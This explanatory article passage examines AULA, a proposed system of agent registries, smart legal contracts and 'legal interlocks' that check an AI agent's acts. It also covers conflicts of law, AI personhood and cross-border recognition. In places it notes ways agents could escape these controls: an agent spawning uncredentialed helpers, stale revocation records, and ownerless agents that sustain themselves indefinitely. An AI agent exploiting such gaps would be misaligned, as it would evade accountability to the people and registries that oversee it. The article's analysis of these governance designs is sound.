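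1. The German and Delaware companies each register their agent. The public entry shows that an identified person or company stands behind the agent and that nobody has revoked its authority. The entry does not name that person or company, but the registrar knows who it is, and a trading partner learns it from what the agent presents and from the contracts they have signed. A cryptographic link between the entry and the software helps to reveal whether someone has altered the agent.
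2. The German company writes a mandate for its agent, and the two companies sign a contract covering their agents' dealings. These documents are "smart legal instruments", which combine ordinary legal wording with clauses that a program can apply.
3. A "legal context clause" in the contract identifies the statutes, regulations and court decisions that matter. The software normally looks up the version in force at the time of each act.
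4. Before the buyer's agent can send the order, a program called the legal interlock checks it against the mandate, the contract and the imported law. The interlock allows the order, blocks it, refers it to a responsible person, or forwards it to the system that holds the full legal records. The seller's interlock checks the buyer's authority and applies the same contract.
5. Each interlock sends a signed report of the contract version it applied and the decision it reached. Software compares the two reports, normally after the order has gone through, and records any mismatch against both companies.

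The interlock resembles the governor in an electronic institution, but each company runs its own, and the rules come from contracts and national law instead of from a marketplace's designer.

Earlier systems required someone to translate a word like "cleaned" into code. Blycha and colleagues avoid this by letting the code in a clause differ in meaning from the words beside it. In their example, a contract tells an agent to act "as a good agent", and the paired code makes it call home five times a day to ask how many cinema tickets to buy. In the data order, a promise to deliver "cleaned" records could be paired with code that has the buyer pay four cents for each record that passes a named program. If 9,700 records passed, the interlock would approve a payment of $388. But if the dispute reached a court, the words would by default prevail over the code, so the buyer could still argue that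 some of the 9,700 records were not clean.

If a clause has no code, the contract can name a person or an AI model to judge whether an act fits the clause's wording. That judgement is advisory unless the contract gives it more weight.

The paper is inconsistent about orders above an agent's limit. If the German company had set the limit at $200, the interlock described in one passage would refer the $400 order to a person, who could approve it. But in a worked example about two payment agents, the interlock refuses an act above the limit outright.

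In a sample exchange in an appendix, one agent has authority to buy up to 50,000 Australian dollars' worth of data licences and asks to spend 12,000. A second agent confirms, among other things, that the first is registered and that the purchase is within its authority, then answers "allow". None of these checks concerns the quality of the data. The second agent can also rely on a saved copy of the registry's record, so if it is not told that a credential has been revoked, it may keep accepting that credential until it expires.

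Comparing the two reports could show that the buyer applied an old version of the contract. The registry's seal identifies the right version, but the companies have to set out in the contract what happens next. For important transactions, they can instead require both interlocks to approve an act before it happens. This would stop either side from acting alone, but a buyer that disputed the count could then delay the seller's payment indefinitely unless the contract included a way to resolve the deadlock.

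### Two laws for one delivery

The legal context clause can import a law without settling whether it is the right one. For the data order, the German company might owe nothing under Delaware's sales statute but would probably owe $388 under the United Nations sales convention.

AULA could even make this disagreement harder to notice in advance. The software selects the relevant law based partly on the other party's location, which is Delaware for the buyer and Germany for the seller. A carelessly written clause could therefore lead the buyer's interlock to apply Delaware's statute and the seller's to apply German law, which includes the convention. The buyer's interlock would then block a payment that the seller's interlock classified as due. The comparison would reveal the mismatch but not determine which law governed the order.

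The companies could prevent this by naming one governing law and stating whether the convention applies. They could also agree on a price per good record and make that the buyer's only remedy, as in the earlier marketplace rulebook. Both interlocks would then reach $388, but the figure would come from the contract rather than the imported law.

The clause would be more useful for mandatory rules. If the file contained personal details of people in Germany, the interlocks could apply European data-protection law and stop the transfer before it happened, which escrow and arbitration can't do. But the software would have to identify what was in the file, and a seller could register it under the wrong description. Someone might also have to judge whether the seller had a lawful reason to share the details, because a simple coded rule can't determine that.

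Finding the current law is also difficult. Australia's federal register lets software retrieve legislation as it stood on a chosen date, and New Zealand is testing a similar service. The American services that Blycha and colleagues list cover federal law, so the software would have to work from the published text of Delaware's statute. Even the latest text would not settle whether a data file counts as goods.

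### Limits, evidence and patents

Blycha and colleagues concede that their system can record who approved an act but cannot make that person think about it first. They also warn that a badly drafted instrument can cause more harm than it prevents. If the contract named an outdated checking program, for example, the interlocks could apply the mistake to thousands of orders before anyone noticed.

A contract between two companies also does not cover harm to outsiders. If a lender used the bad records and wrongly refused someone a loan, that person would have to rely on ordinary negligence law or any applicable statute. Blycha and colleagues think the most significant legal question they leave open is how such claims relate to the companies' own division of liability.

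The design can't control people who stay outside it. Registered companies can refuse to deal with unregistered agents, but those agents can still trade with anyone who accepts them. A registered agent might also create a helper through software that doesn't issue the necessary credentials. The benefit to an economy therefore depends on the share of its agents that are registered.

No results yet show how large that benefit would be. Simulations comparing AULA with existing controls were under way on a supercomputer in November 2026. The closest evidence in the paper comes from researchers at Flinders University in Australia, who placed a fixed layer of rules between users and four AI models answering questions for public agencies. The layer improved all four models across about 12,600 scored answers. But the researchers limited their recommendations to single answers and excluded agents that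 take actions, so the study provides little evidence about purchases.

Most of the paper's authors work for Nooriam, a company that has applied for patents on the architecture, and three also work for LexChip, which has applied for a patent on related hardware. Nooriam developed and manages the two protocols for reading the register and checking an agent's authority. The protocols are meant to be open, and a government could replace Nooriam's registry software with its own, but the paper grants no licence under the patent applications. Blycha and colleagues argue that AI companies should not own or operate the legal infrastructure that governs them, because they would have a conflict of interest. The same concern applies to Nooriam, which could profit if governments made registration compulsory.

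### Whether an agent should be a legal person

AULA makes a person or company answerable for each agent. The law could instead make the agent itself a legal person, as it does with companies. Hadfield and Koh describe agents that could sue and be sued in their own names, provided they held assets that a court, or a digital equivalent, could seize.

Legal action against an agent itself would be most useful when the agent has no owner. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes a program that earns enough to pay for its own servers and can keep running indefinitely. Such an agent can't be registered to a principal because it has none. The paper compares it to a ship, which the authorities can arrest and take to court when the owner is far away. The comparison works well for money the agent keeps in a bank or marketplace, but less well for the program, which may have copies on other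 computers.

AULA excludes ownerless agents. An agent without a clear owner can't register, and one that loses contact with its owner eventually loses its authority. This protects companies that deal only with registered agents, but it doesn't compensate anyone an agent has already harmed.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) instead proposes a type of company for AI agents, called an A-corp. It would have human owners and its own assets, and it could sue and be sued. Owners could give it a separate fund instead of letting an agent use all their bank accounts. By default, they would have limited liability, so they would not have to pay the A-corp's debts from their own money.

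Suppose the German company put $5,000 into an A-corp, and a configuration error led the agent to place 100 unwanted orders for $400 each. The sellers would be owed $40,000 but could recover at most $5,000 in total. If the agent had acted directly for the German company, the company would have been liable for any orders the sellers could enforce.

*Operational Agency* (2026) describes critics' fear that if agents were legal persons, developers and users would hide behind them to avoid liability. Nobody can send an agent to prison, and suing one is pointless if it has no money beyond what its creators supplied. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) presents the argument that this protection would give companies less reason to make AI safe. It mentions compulsory insurance and human oversight as possible safeguards, but says they would require substantial changes to existing law.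 *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) accepts that corporate structures could be created for AI systems, as long as any limit on liability is transparent and follows the rules for other companies.

The objection is strong, but it applies to any underfunded company. The German company could already buy its data through a subsidiary with $5,000 in the bank. Compulsory insurance would matter most for the people whose personal details were in the records, because they had no chance to ask for escrow as sellers can. For the original $400 order, legal personhood would add little, because both agents have owners who can pay.

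### Three routes to worldwide reach

A national register would not cover a trade between Germany and Delaware unless the other jurisdiction accepted it. Governments could agree on common rules by treaty or recognise one another's registers, and companies could adopt the rules by contract.

| Route | Who would have to agree | What happens to those who refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | National governments, often with their legislatures' approval | Their courts need not apply the treaty |
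| Mutual recognition of registries | Governments or registrars, in pairs or groups | Other countries may treat their agents as unregistered |
| Private contract | The two companies, or the members of a marketplace | They lose access to those partners but can trade elsewhere |

A treaty would do the most to settle what courts must accept, as the New York Convention does for arbitration awards. But important countries may stay out, as Germany and the United States have stayed out of the 2005 United Nations convention on electronic contracts. A treaty on agents would have to deal with harder questions, such as who is responsible for an act that nobody foresaw.

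Recognising registries would require less agreement, because each country could keep its own contract law. Twenty countries negotiating in pairs would need 190 agreements, which a shared list of approved registries would avoid. Under AULA, software in one country could use a key from such a list to check another registry's signature. Blycha and colleagues suggest that Australia and Singapore could start by building on their existing cooperation on AI and digital policy.

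A valid signature would show that an agent was registered, but a foreign court would not have to accept the legal effect of the agent's mandate unless the governments had also agreed to recognize it. Registries might also compete for applicants by checking them less carefully, much as some countries attract shipowners with lenient rules. Other countries could remove a careless registry from their lists, but this would cut off its honest users as well.

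Private contract is the easiest way to start, because the German and Delaware companies could adopt the rules without waiting for any government. An arbitration clause would let them enforce an award abroad under the New York Convention. However, the companies could not bind outsiders or set aside mandatory rules, and European consumers would often remain free to go to court.

A seller could also reject unregistered agents on its own. If only one buyer in twenty had a registered agent, the seller would lose 95 per cent of its potential customers. A bank worried about fraud might accept that loss, but a data seller probably wouldn't. ICANN could impose its dispute policy because it coordinates the domain-name system, and no organisation has similar control over AI agents. A large payment network might come closest, since an agent that refused its terms would find it harder to pay.

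Even two willing companies would have to choose whose system decides the cases their interlocks forward. Blycha and colleagues compare this to choosing a governing law or a court, but have not settled how to keep the choice neutral when the companies are in different countries.
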